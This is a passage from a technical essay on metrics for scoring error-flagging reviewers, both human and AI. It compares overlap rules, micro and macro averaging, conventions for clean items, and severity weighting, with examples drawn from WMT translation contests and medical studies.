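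| Test set | F1 of the two human sets | F1 of Qwen3 235b, an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 44% and 41% | 29% |
| English to Chinese, 2022 | 28% and 30% | 30% |
| English to German, 2023 | 37% and 38% | 31% |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 40% and 42% | 40% |

The AI model scored almost the same on the two test sets from 2022, but it was at least 12 points behind the annotators on one and level with them on the other. We can therefore learn little from an F1 of 30% until we know how well a second expert would have done on the same texts. An organisation that scores its reviewers against one expert's marks should have another expert mark some of the same items, or it may conclude that competent reviewers are failing.

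Differences over error boundaries seem to be the smaller reason for the low agreement. In the study by Popov and colleagues, the third linguist's F1 rose from about 40% with partial credit to 53.1% when only the meaning had to match. Nearly half of the marks still had no counterpart, so the linguists mostly disagreed about what was an error at all. They agreed more about serious errors. The third linguist marked 65% of the errors that a colleague had rated as major, compared with 47% of all errors.

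However, AI flags can match experts' marks better than another expert's do. Popov and colleagues also had one of three AI models merge the flags of all three into a single report. When any overlap counted as a match, this report had an F1 of 52.1% against the linguists' marks, higher than the third linguist's 45.5%. This may be because combining several opinions removes some of the quirks of each.

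### Accepting any flag inside the error

Partial credit treats the boundaries in the key as correct, which is questionable if equally careful people draw them differently. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) examined a collection in which several people had marked the invented content in 154 AI-written texts. When two people's marks on a text differed, one person's marks lay entirely inside the other's in 22.3% of cases. For example, one person might mark only a wrong year and another the whole phrase that contains it.

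Belikova and Rykov propose a score that accepts both. Span Coverage F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares:

precision = flags that lie entirely inside an error ÷ all flags

recall = errors that contain at least one whole flag ÷ all errors

A flag that is narrower than the error counts in full, but one that extends beyond the error doesn't count. In the fox sentence, if the errors are "quick" and "fox", the flag "The quick" is not a hit, and the reviewer scores 0.50. If the reviewer had flagged "quick" and the key had listed "The quick", the score would have been 1.00.

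To see how much this matters, they scored each person's marks against two keys built from the others' marks. The narrow key contained only the text that most of the others had marked, and the broad key contained all the text that at least one had marked.

| Score | Narrow key | Broad key |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match F1 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| F1 from character counts | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

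Span Coverage F1 nearly doubles with the broad key, because more of each person's marks then fall inside it. The other two scores fall.

Unlike counting any overlap as a match, Span Coverage F1 doesn't reward highlighting too much, but a reviewer can score well by highlighting almost nothing. Belikova and Rykov tested artificial flags that covered one character in each error. The flags contained only 3.1% of the erroneous text but received a perfect score of 1.00. The formula also doesn't require one-to-one matching, so a reviewer who flags five separate words in one wrong sentence has five correct flags, which can offset several false ones elsewhere. Belikova and Rykov recommend also reporting a score that measures the amount of overlap. Span Coverage F1 would suit a review tool in which people click on a problem instead of highlighting it, since a click can show that they found the error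 but not how far they think it extends.

### Matching by meaning

People who review code or reports often write comments without highlighting anything, so the scorer has to decide whether a comment describes an error in the key. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of AI code reviewers, does this in two steps. A comment is a hit if it names the right file, a compatible type of problem and a location within five lines of the known error. If the file is right but the line or type is not, a language model classifies the comment, and a partial match counts as half a hit. The first step settles about 70% of cases.

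Two papers from 2026 compared language models with people at the matching. *From Static to Dynamic* tested two models on whether code review comments identified a known defect. Their agreement with human judges was 0.70 and 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, two doctoral students in security judged 50 reported vulnerabilities without seeing the model's decisions. The students agreed with each other on all 50, and the model agreed with them on 48. In the other two cases, the model rejected a real match.

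The figure of 48 out of 50 may make the model look better than it is. If only ten of the 50 reports were real matches, for example, the model would have rejected a fifth of them. Each wrongly rejected match lowers the reviewer's measured precision and recall. The researchers also checked every match the model accepted in the full study and found only one mistake, so this model was probably too strict rather than too lenient. Anyone who uses a model to score human reviewers should have people check a sample of the rejected matches as well as the accepted ones.

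*JuICE* compared two ways of deciding whether two marks concern the same problem. The first measured overlap as the number of words the marks share, divided by the number of words in either. The second had a language model read both marks and their explanations, then decide. The two methods agreed best when the overlap rule required more than 20% of the words to be shared, and even then one method predicted the other with an average F1 of only 0.79. Such a low threshold suggests that marks for the same error often cover rather different words. Overlap is a workable substitute when flags come without explanations, but it makes little sense to ignore explanations when reviewers have given them.

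### Right place, wrong reason

A flag can also be in the right place for the wrong reason. A reviewer might highlight a dose in a clinical note because the abbreviation looks unclear, without realising that the dose is ten times too high. All the overlap rules would count this as a hit.

Requiring the right explanation can lower scores substantially. Al Mdfaa and colleagues tested a simple program that lists every difference between a recitation transcript and the correct text. Its F1 was 82.6% for finding the right places, but 52.5% when it also had to classify each difference, for example as a mistake, a harmless repetition or an accepted spelling. They counted a flag with the wrong label as both a false flag and a miss. That is reasonable for an app that corrects learners, because someone who repeats a phrase after taking a breath hasn't made a mistake.

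The reason matters even more when a reviewer only accepts or rejects a whole item, since someone who rejects almost everything will reject almost every flawed item too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations. Each flawed recommendation broke exactly one of the customer's requirements, such as a limited budget. The models rejected over 99% of the flawed recommendations, but some also rejected many sound ones, and in one condition a model rejected 96% of the sound ones. The high hit rate could therefore have come from indiscriminate rejection. To check, Chen and colleagues counted "right-reason hits", rejections of flawed recommendations that name the requirement actually broken. These made up 98.1% of all hits, so the models had nearly always identified the real fault.

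Human reviewers may do less well on a check of whether they identified the actual error. One doctor in the *MEDEC* study, for example, often recognised that a hospital note was flawed but named the wrong sentence. The check takes little effort, because the reviewer only has to write down what is wrong.

Suppose a reviewer rejects all ten flawed reports in a batch but names the real fault in only six. Recall is 1.00 if any rejection counts and 0.60 if the reason has to be right. The first figure is the relevant one if someone rewrites every rejected report from scratch. If someone corrects only the fault the reviewer named, four reports will go out with their original errors.

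## Should scores be pooled over all errors or averaged over items?

A reviewer usually checks many items, so the results have to be combined. Micro-averaging adds up the hits, flags and errors from all the items and calculates each score once from the totals. Macro-averaging calculates the score for each item and then takes the mean. The choice can change which of two reviewers scores higher, largely because the two methods treat clean items (those with no errors in the answer key) very differently.

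The F1 formula simplifies to twice the hits divided by the sum of flags and errors, which gives:

micro precision = all hits ÷ all flags

micro recall = all hits ÷ all errors

micro F1 = 2 × all hits ÷ (all flags + all errors)

F1 of one item = 2 × hits in the item ÷ (flags in the item + errors in the item)

macro F1 = sum of the items' F1 scores ÷ number of items

Micro-averaging gives every error and every flag the same weight. Macro-averaging gives every item the same weight, whether it contains ten errors or none.

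### How averaging changes the winner

In the example of the five AI-written reports, we calculated the F1 scores of reviewers A and B from pooled counts, so they were micro-averages. This table adds the F1 for each report.

| Report | Errors | A: hits | A: flags | A: F1 | B: hits | B: flags | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0.63 | 3 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
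| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Macro F1 | | | | 0.62 | | | 0.83 |
| Micro F1 | | | | 0.64 | | | 0.56 |

A wins on micro F1 and B wins on macro F1, by a wider margin. (For a clean report that the reviewer left alone, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. The table counts it as 1, which is a common choice but not the only one.)

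Each reviewer's lead comes almost entirely from a single report. Micro F1 is an average of the reports' F1 scores, weighted by each report's number of flags plus its number of errors. The first report has 64% of the weight for A (16 of 25) and 72% for B (13 of 18). Without that report, B leads on micro F1 too, by 0.80 to 0.67.

B's lead on macro F1 comes from report 4, where A raised one false flag and lost a fifth of the total score. A and B are nearly level over the other four reports. Report 4 has a weight of only 1 in 25 in A's micro F1.

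It makes sense for a report with many errors to dominate the micro-average if each error does separate harm. But many errors can have one cause, such as a wrong exchange rate applied to every figure in a table, and a reviewer who notices the cause gets credit for all of them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in translation. Some AI systems that were supposed to translate English into Egyptian Arabic often produced Modern Standard Arabic instead, and annotators marked many of these segments as wrong from beginning to end. An evaluation program's micro-average for that language pair therefore depended heavily on whether it noticed the wrong dialect.

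### What score should a clean item get?

If an item has no errors and the reviewer raised no flags, F1 is undefined, and the scorer has to choose a convention. The choice doesn't affect micro F1 if any item has an error or a flag, because an item with neither adds nothing to the totals. It can change macro F1 a lot. This table applies four conventions to the example and adds a reviewer who flags nothing.

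| Convention | A | B | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean items left alone score 1 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Clean items left alone score 0 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Leave out clean items that have no flags | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Leave out all clean items | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0 |

Scoring a clean item with no flags as 1 seems natural, since the reviewer was right to leave it alone. Perrella and colleagues do this by setting precision to 1 when there are no flags and recall to 1 when there are no errors. But a reviewer who never flags anything then gets a macro F1 equal to the share of clean items. In one of their test sets, of English-to-Spanish translations from 2024, 77.4% of the segments were clean, so a reviewer who flagged nothing would have scored 0.77.

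Scoring 0 avoids this, and a scorer can end up doing it by accident if the software returns 0 for every division by zero. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, define precision, recall and F1 this way, although they average over classes (such as "spam" and "not spam"), not items. It is a poor choice for clean items, which then score 0 whether the reviewer raises no flags or many false ones. A perfect reviewer of our five reports would score only 0.60, and the maximum would change with the share of clean reports in the batch.

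Leaving out only the clean items that have no flags penalises false flags without rewarding reviewers for flagging nothing. But the reviewers' averages then cover different reports. A's average covers four reports and B's covers three, because A flagged something in report 4 and B didn't.

Leaving out all clean items compares the reviewers on the same three reports, and their scores become almost equal. A's false flag in report 4 also no longer affects the score, so this convention works only if the scorer reports false flags on clean items separately.

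Whichever convention we choose, F1 on a clean item can't distinguish a small mistake from a large one. One false flag reduces it to 0, and nine more make no difference. If A had raised ten false flags in report 4, A's macro F1 would still be 0.62, while micro F1 would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.47. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this on human annotations of translations by adding up to six false error marks to each, one at a time. F1 fell with every added mark when the original annotation contained errors. When the translation was clean, only 17.3% of the added marks lowered F1, because only the first one in each series had any effect.

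Lyu and colleagues propose a score that falls gradually. SoftF1 adds up the characters on which the reviewer and the key disagree, counting a character in a major error as 1 and a character in a minor error as 0.5. It then compares this mismatch with the length of the text:

soft precision = 1 − mismatch ÷ (text length + total marked by the reviewer)

soft recall = 1 − mismatch ÷ (text length + total marked in the key)

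SoftF1 is the harmonic mean of the two. On a clean text of 100 characters, a false flag of 5 characters (marked as major) gives a SoftF1 of 0.95, and one of 50 characters gives 0.57. This improves on F1. But the formula treats misses the same way, so if a 100-character text contains a wrong dose 5 characters long and the reviewer flags nothing, SoftF1 is also 0.95. Lyu and colleagues designed the score mainly to help an AI model choose among its own candidate annotations. If it were used to measure human review, someone who flagged nothing without reading the text would get a nearly perfect score, as long as the errors were short and rare.

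The effect of clean items also depends on what the scorer treats as an item. Suppose each of our five reports has ten pages and the 13 errors are on eight of them. If the item is the page, 42 of 50 items are clean, and the reviewer who flags nothing has a macro F1 of 0.84 instead of 0.40. Micro F1 is still 0. Dividing the text into smaller items therefore raises the macro F1 of a reviewer who flags nothing, at least if clean items with no flags score 1.

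### Two formulas for macro F1

Macro F1 has a second ambiguity, because researchers use the name for two calculations. Opitz and Burst call them "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages". Averaged F1, which we have used so far, calculates F1 for each item and takes the mean. F1 of averages takes the mean precision and the mean recall first, and then combines those two numbers:

F1 of averages = 2 × mean precision × mean recall ÷ (mean precision + mean recall)

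Both formulas are in use. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) defines macro F1 as the F1 of averages. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) finds an early mention of that formula in a 2009 paper and lists several later studies that used it. All these papers average over classes, but the arithmetic is the same for items.

The next table applies both formulas to the five reports. As in the paper by Perrella and colleagues, precision is 1 where there are no flags and recall is 1 where there are no errors.

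| Reviewer | Mean precision | Mean recall | F1 of averages | Averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Flags nothing | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

A's score rises by 0.10 when the formula changes from averaged F1 to F1 of averages, mainly because of report 4. That report had no errors to find, but A raised a false flag, so A's precision there is 0 and A's recall is 1. Under averaged F1, the report scores 0. Under F1 of averages, the recall of 1 raises A's mean recall, which is then combined with the precision A earned on other reports.

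Opitz and Burst prove that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1. With *n* items, where P and R are an item's precision and recall and S is the sum of all the precisions and recalls, the difference is:

difference = (1 ÷ (n × S)) × the sum, over all ordered pairs of items *i* and *j*, of (Pᵢ × Rⱼ − Pⱼ × Rᵢ)² ÷ ((Pᵢ + Rᵢ) × (Pⱼ + Rⱼ))

The sum skips items whose precision and recall are both 0. Every term contains a square, so none can be negative. A term is large when the reviewer had high precision and low recall on one item and the reverse on the other. For A, pairs that include report 4 account for about three-quarters of the difference.

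The F1 of averages can exceed the averaged F1 by as much as 0.50. Opitz and Burst show that the difference only approaches this limit when averaging over classes, but it can reach the limit when averaging over items if some are clean. For example, a reviewer might flag nothing in a flawed report and raise a false flag in a clean one. The reviewer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0 on the flawed report, and a precision of 0 and a recall of 1 on the clean one. F1 is 0 on each report, so the averaged F1 is 0, as it should be for someone who got everything wrong. Mean precision and mean recall are both 0.50, so the F1 of averages is 0.50.

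Opitz and Burst also compared the two formulas by scoring a program that guessed at random on 1,000 randomly generated data sets in which 95% of the examples belonged to one class. Its F1 of averages reached about 0.56, while its averaged F1 never exceeded about 0.41. The two formulas ranked the results similarly but far from identically, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

The choice of formula could have changed the winner of the 2025 contest on marking translation errors. Lavie and colleagues calculated F1 for each of 16 language pairs and averaged the results. Google's GemSpanEval came first with 13.47%, ahead of XCOMET-XXL, an existing program that the organisers had included for comparison, which scored 12.61%. If we instead calculate F1 from each program's published mean precision and recall, XCOMET-XXL comes first with 15.8%, and GemSpanEval has 15.6%.

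Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 because F1 of averages gives too high a score to a program whose errors are lopsided, and they ask researchers at least to specify which formula they used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* adds that F1 of averages is harder to interpret, since it multiplies the precision of each class by the recall of every other class. We would also choose averaged F1 for human review, because it at least describes how well the reviewer handled a typical item, whereas F1 of averages can combine good precision on one patient's notes with good recall on another's.

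### What happens when a reviewer deletes flags

Averaged F1 still has the problem with clean items. To test how serious it is, Perrella and colleagues took the errors that four AI models had marked in translations from 2022 to 2024 and deleted some of the marks at random, with a higher probability each time. Random deletion removes correct marks as well as false ones, so a sensible score should fall. Micro F1 fell but macro F1 rose under exact match, any overlap and partial credit.

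About 46% of the translated segments were clean, with the share ranging from 18.9% to 77.4% depending on the test set. Perrella and colleagues then exploited this by deleting the mark whenever a model had marked just one error in a segment. Macro F1 rose even further, while micro F1 ended up close to its level after a similar amount of random deletion.

Deleting flags can raise macro F1 even when the reviewer then finds fewer errors. For example, a reviewer raises one flag in each of ten reports. Four of the reports are clean and the other six have two errors each. Three of the flags are hits, so three reports have an F1 of 0.67, the other seven have an F1 of 0, and macro F1 is 0.20. If the reviewer deletes all ten flags, the four clean reports each score 1 and macro F1 doubles to 0.40, although the reviewer now finds no errors. Micro F1 falls from 0.27 to 0.

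Perrella and colleagues tested only AI models, many of whose flags were wrong. A careful human reviewer might gain nothing by deleting flags. If B deletes the flag from every report that has only one flag, B's macro F1 falls from 0.83 to 0.49, because both deleted flags were right. The same change raises A's macro F1 from 0.62 to 0.82, because A's only lone flag was the false one in report 4. The effect therefore depends on how often lone flags are right and on how many items are clean.

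But even a careful reviewer who knew the scoring method would have a reason to hold back under macro-averaging. Suppose a reviewer has found nothing in a clinical note except one dose that might be wrong. Flagging the dose gives the note an F1 of 1 if the dose is wrong and 0 if it is right, and staying silent gives the reverse. To maximise macro F1, the reviewer should flag the dose only if it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. Under micro-averaging, the threshold is half of the reviewer's current F1. For A, whose micro F1 is 0.64, an extra flag is worth raising if it is more than 32% likely to be correct. A reviewer who is 40% sure that a dose is wrong would do well to mention it, but doing so would lower their expected score under macro-averaging.

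### How averaging has changed contest results

Results from translation contests show how much this choice can change a ranking. Perrella and colleagues rescored 13 programs on two language pairs from the 2025 contest, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, giving partial credit for overlapping marks. The table shows five of the programs.

| Program | Precision | Recall | Rank on micro F1 | Rank on macro F1 |
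|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235b | 17.4% | 31.5% | 1 | 10 |
| GemSpanEval (second entry) | 16.3% | 28.6% | 2 | 4 |
| AIP (second entry) | 37.3% | 12.0% | 6 | 3 |
| AIP (main entry) | 35.2% | 10.3% | 10 | 2 |
| AutoLQA 4.1 | 24.4% | 5.8% | 13 | 1 |

AutoLQA 4.1 found fewer errors than any other program and came last on micro F1, but first on macro F1. The top three programs on macro F1 were the three with the lowest recall. High precision explains part of AIP's success, since its flags were right about twice as often as those of most other programs. But precision doesn't explain why AutoLQA 4.1 beat AIP, because AutoLQA 4.1 had lower precision and recall than AIP.

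The order of the top systems is less certain than the general pattern. Lavie and colleagues published their own macro F1 scores for the same two language pairs, and AutoLQA 4.1 scored well below AIP (15.4% against 26.4% for English to Korean). They matched errors by counting characters and gave half credit for a mark with the wrong severity. These differences in scoring may not explain the whole discrepancy, because Perrella and colleagues also ranked AutoLQA 4.1 first on macro F1 when they counted characters but ignored severity.

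Lavie and colleagues also found that, across all 16 language pairs, micro and macro F1 ranked two systems in opposite orders. GemSpanEval won on micro F1, the contest's main measure, with 13.47% against 11.63% for AIP. On macro F1, AIP had 30.33% and GemSpanEval had 13.53%. The organisers suggest that AIP does well on most segments but does worse on a few segments or language pairs with a lot of erroneous text, such as the Arabic translations in the wrong dialect.

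Clean segments probably matter too. AIP's macro lead over GemSpanEval was largest for English to Japanese, at 44.8% against 8.3%, and Perrella and colleagues counted 73.3% of those segments as clean. For Japanese to Chinese, where only 27.0% were clean, AIP scored 25.8% and GemSpanEval 25.7%. The pattern has exceptions, such as English to Maasai, where 63.2% of segments were clean but AIP led by less than five points.

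For 14 of the contest's language pairs, a second person annotated the translations, and the organisers scored the second person's marks against the first person's.

| Language pair | Second annotator: micro F1 | Second annotator: macro F1 | Share of clean segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese | 12.0% | 64.3% | 73.3% |
| English to Chinese | 12.3% | 59.8% | 68.6% |
| English to Czech | 18.2% | 60.7% | 64.1% |
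| English to Italian | 30.6% | 52.2% | 55.3% |
| English to Maasai | 93.4% | 96.3% | 63.2% |

For English to Japanese, the same marks look like almost complete disagreement on micro F1 and fairly good agreement on macro F1. Much of the macro score presumably comes from segments that both people left unmarked. If each of those segments counted as 1, someone who marked nothing would have scored about 73%, nine points more than the second annotator. Marking nothing would also have outscored the second annotator on the Chinese, Czech and Italian translations in the table. An organisation that scored its reviewers this way could rank someone who did no work above a professional.

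The low micro scores are based on character counts, so they depend on how much text each person highlighted as well as on whether they noticed the same errors. In Maasai, annotators often marked whole segments as errors, which left little room to disagree about boundaries and may explain the high score for that language.

Perrella and colleagues recommend micro-averaging for contests like these. WMT used macro-averaging in 2019 and 2020 and reported both in 2025. WMT (2026) made micro-averaging with partial credit the main measure for its next contest, and cited Perrella and colleagues' paper.

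### When each item should count equally

The case for macro-averaging is strongest when each item is a separate decision or affects a different person. Suppose six patients each have an AI-written clinical note. The first note has ten errors and the others have one each. Reviewer C finds nine of the errors in the first note and none in the others. Reviewer D finds the error in each of the other five notes and none in the first.

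| Reviewer | Micro recall | Macro recall | Patients whose notes are fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 |
| D | 0.33 | 0.83 | 5 |

C scores higher on micro recall, and D scores higher on macro recall. Most hospitals would prefer D, unless the errors in the first note were much more dangerous. The same reasoning applies to the earlier debt cases, because a defendant whose case the reviewer got wrong gains nothing from good work on someone else's. All six notes contain errors, so the comparison doesn't depend on how recall is defined for a note with none.

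Micro-averaging is better when the items are arbitrary pieces of a larger whole. A translated manual has thousands of segments, but readers use it as a whole, and an error does about the same harm whether or not it shares a segment with another error. Moving the segment boundaries can also change a macro-average even if the reviewer's work stays the same. It doesn't change a micro-average as long as no flag or error crosses a boundary.

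Macro-averages are also less stable when most items have few errors. Recall on an item with one error can only be 0 or 1, yet it counts as much as recall on an item with ten. In our example, A's single false flag in report 4 changed macro F1 by 0.20. With 500 reports instead of five, the same flag would change it by 0.002.

If items should count equally but many are clean, the scorer can report macro F1 for the flawed items only and, separately, how often the reviewer flagged clean ones. In the example, A has a macro F1 of 0.70 on the three flawed reports and flagged one of the two clean reports. B has 0.71 and flagged neither clean report. The reviewers did about equally well on the flawed reports and differed on the clean ones, which a reader couldn't tell from their macro F1 scores over all five reports, 0.62 and 0.83. A reviewer who flagged nothing would have a macro F1 of 0, and their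 perfect record on clean reports would no longer raise it.

WMT's 2026 contest separates them in a similar way. Alongside the task of marking errors, WMT added one in which programs only classify each segment as error-free or not, so that error-free segments could be released without further human work. A segment counts as error-free if the human annotators marked no errors in it and gave it a quality score of at least 85 out of 100. Programs in the error-marking task are also entered in the new one unless their developers opt out, and any segment in which they mark no errors counts as classified error-free.

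For this task, WMT chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as the main measure, because one of the two answers is likely to be much more common than the other. MCC is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance. For a reviewer who flags items or leaves them alone, the formula is:

MCC = (flawed items flagged × clean items left alone − flawed items left alone × clean items flagged) ÷ √(flawed items × clean items × items flagged × items left alone)

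A flagged all three flawed reports and one of the two clean ones, so A's MCC is (3 × 1 − 0 × 1) ÷ √(3 × 2 × 4 × 1), or 0.61. B's is 1.00. If a reviewer flags every report or none, the formula again gives 0 ÷ 0, which scorers usually count as 0. WMT's baselines include a program that labels every segment as containing errors, so entrants can see what they would score without any judgement. Like other item-level scores, MCC ignores how many errors the reviewer found in each item, so it can only supplement a score for individual errors.

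A score can also combine pooling and averaging. Both Perrella and colleagues and the organisers of the 2025 contest pooled the segments within each language pair and then averaged over the language pairs, so that a pair with many segments didn't dominate. A company whose reviewers check 1,000 short AI-written emails and 50 long contracts could likewise calculate one micro F1 for the emails and another for the contracts, then average the two. Emails and contracts would then count equally, and a clean email that the reviewer left alone wouldn't raise the score.

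## How should severity, error types and differences between reviewers enter the score?

The recall figures so far count a wrong dose and a misspelled street name equally. Severity-weighted recall gives each error a weight and measures how much of the total weight the reviewer found:

severity-weighted recall = total weight of the hits ÷ total weight of all errors in the answer key

Suppose an AI-written report contains two major errors weighted 5 each and eight minor errors weighted 1 each, for a total weight of 18.

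| Reviewer | Major errors found | Minor errors found | Recall | Severity-weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| F | 2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

E missed only one error, but it was a major one. F missed four, all minor, and comes out ahead once severity counts.

### Choosing the weights

F's lead depends on the weight given to major errors. If a major error counts as much as four minor ones, the two reviewers tie at 0.75. At a weight of 3, E leads 0.79 to 0.71, and at a weight of 24, F leads 0.93 to 0.57.

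Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, gives major, moderate and minor comments on research papers weights of 3, 2 and 1. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM* (a different Wu), use 24, 8 and 1 for severe, moderate and mild harm. Their test scores treatment plans that AI systems and physicians wrote for 100 patient cases, so its recall is the weighted share of appropriate actions that a plan includes, not the share of errors that a reviewer flags. They tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest for which a small change hardly altered the ranking of the AI systems. This makes the ranking stable but doesn't establish that one severe error does as much harm as 24 mild ones. The people who deal with the consequences of errors are better placed to judge that, preferably before they see anyone's scores.

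Weighting sometimes makes little difference. Wu took 20 submissions to computer architecture conferences and compared the comments of human reviewers with those of ten AI reviewers, all run on Claude Opus 4.7. The human comments served as the answer key, so the reviewer scored here was a machine. Across the papers, its severity-weighted and plain recall had a correlation of 0.99. It matched 96% of the major human comments, 86% of the moderate ones and 41% of the minor ones. (A model assigned these severity labels when it converted the human reviews into lists.)

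The high correlation is unsurprising, because over two-thirds of the human comments were moderate and the weights differ little. Even with NOHARM's weights, the AI's recall over all the comments would rise only from 0.84 to about 0.90. The correlation was also calculated across papers, not reviewers, so it doesn't imply that weighting would leave a ranking of reviewers unchanged. Some reviewers correct punctuation but don't check doses, and their recall would be lower for severe errors than for minor ones.

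### How reliably people grade severity

Weights help only if people broadly agree on which errors are severe. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 clinical reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, judged whether 117 errors planted in a medical AI test would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Two people judged each error and agreed on 69.2% of them, which is hardly better than chance. The reviewers answered "yes" 80.3% of the time, and two people answering "yes" at random at that rate would agree on 68% of the errors.

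Much of the disagreement came from four types of error, including fabricated evidence and overconfidence. Without them, agreement rose to 84%. These errors affect how much a reader trusts the advice more than they affect the advice itself, so a question about diagnosis and treatment suits them poorly. A severity scale should therefore describe the kinds of harm that matter for the output in question.

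Small disagreements about severity can matter when the weights rise steeply with severity. Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade how serious it would be to omit each fact from a clinical note, and a clinician then graded 20 of the facts. The clinician agreed with the models on 14 and was never more than one grade away. But of the seven facts the models had graded "critical", the clinician graded four "supporting". Under NOHARM's weights, a one-grade difference at the top of the scale would change an error's weight from 24 to 8.

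Seniority also affects the grades. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists reviewed AI-written reports on 561 chest X-rays together with the original reports by radiologists. Three reviewers read each report without knowing its source. Those still in training graded more errors as clinically significant than their senior colleagues did. The three most senior radiologists then re-examined every case in which anyone had flagged a critical error and decided by majority. The share of reports with a critical error fell from 4.6% to 3.1% for the AI reports and from 3.0% to 1.2% for the originals, so the ratio of the AI rate to the original rate rose from about 1.5 to about 2.6.

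In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise moved it down a grade. This limits the influence of one physician who overrates harm, but it also downgrades a truly severe error if one physician underrates it.

### Why false flags need a severity too

A false flag on a comma wastes a few seconds. A false flag on a correct allergy could lead someone to delete it. If the scorer weights the hits, the false flags need weights as well:

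severity-weighted precision = weight of the hits ÷ (weight of the hits + weight of the false flags)

Reviewer F's six hits have a total weight of 14. Suppose F also raised two false flags, which gives a plain precision of 0.75. F's weighted precision is 0.88 if both false flags were minor and 0.58 if both were major. Giving every false flag a weight of 1 would produce 0.88 in either case.

The translation contests give half credit for a flag with the wrong severity. Perrella et al. and Lyu et al. point out that a false minor flag and a false major one count the same under this rule.

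A false flag has no severity in the answer key, so someone has to assign one. Using the reviewer's own label is easy, but a reviewer could then protect their precision by calling every doubtful flag minor. Reviewers also use the labels differently. When one of Wu's AI reviewers and a human raised the same concern, they gave it the same severity only 42% of the time, and the AI's label was more severe in 233 of the 332 disagreements. It seems better to base severity on the harm that would result if someone acted on the flag. NOHARM grades inappropriate treatments this way, by the harm they would cause if a doctor carried them out.

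### Averaging over error types

A reviewer may be good at finding wrong numbers and poor at finding flawed arguments. If wrong numbers are much more common, recall pooled across all errors will hardly show the weakness. Calculating recall separately for each error type and taking the mean gives rare types the same weight as common ones.

The drawback is that a few cases can then decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested AI reviewers, including coarse (an open-source program) and Reviewer3 (a commercial one), on four types of planted error. We calculated the last row from their results.

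| Recall | 'coarse | Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Surface errors in formulas | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| False claims | 19.6% | 28.1% |
| Flawed experiments | 26.3% | 35.4% |
| Faulty reasoning | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| All errors pooled | 20.7% | 26.5% |
| Mean of the four types | 25.5% | 23.1% |

Reviewer3 did better on three of the four error types and on the pooled score, but coarse has the higher mean across types because it did better on faulty reasoning. Reasoning errors are a weak basis for ranking the two programs because the researchers planted them only in proofs, so they came from at most six of the 24 papers.

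Human review has the same problem with rare types. *CARE* (2026), a study of a safety check for AI-written medical summaries, compared clinicians' annotations on several collections of texts. In one, each annotator found only four omissions, and the researchers judged the resulting estimates uninformative. With four errors, recall can only be 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. Someone who plants errors can avoid this by planting more of the rare types. Otherwise, the scorer can merge similar types or publish the counts without averaging them.

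### One reviewer or a team?

The average over reviewers measures how well a typical person does, which is what an organisation needs to know if one person checks each item. A few very different reviewers can make the mean misleading. In Riley and colleagues' earlier test with fake error marks, English-to-German translators left 25% of the fake marks unchanged on average, but the median was only 13.5%, because a few lenient translators raised the mean.

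If several people check the same item, their combined flags matter more than the average person's. Suppose three reviewers check a report with ten errors. Each finds five errors and raises three false flags. All three find the same two errors, exactly two people find another three, and one person alone finds another three. One false flag comes from two people, and the rest come from one person each.

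| Method | Hits | False flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reviewer | 5 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| All flags merged | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Flags from at least two people | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Merging all the reviewers' flags can't lower recall below that of the best reviewer. Precision falls here because the reviewers often found the same errors but rarely raised the same false flags, so merging removed many duplicate correct flags and few duplicate false ones. Precision would rise if they found different errors but shared their false flags. In this example, a majority vote instead raises precision and lowers recall. The two methods have almost the same F1, although the team would behave very differently under each.

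Wu's AI reviewers show the same trade-off. When the number of AI reviewers per paper rose from four to ten, recall rose from 0.72 to 0.85, but precision fell from about 0.76 to 0.69. With four reviewers, 9 of the 38 comments per paper matched no human comment, compared with 29 of 94 with ten. Some of the unmatched comments may have been valid points the human reviewers hadn't written down.

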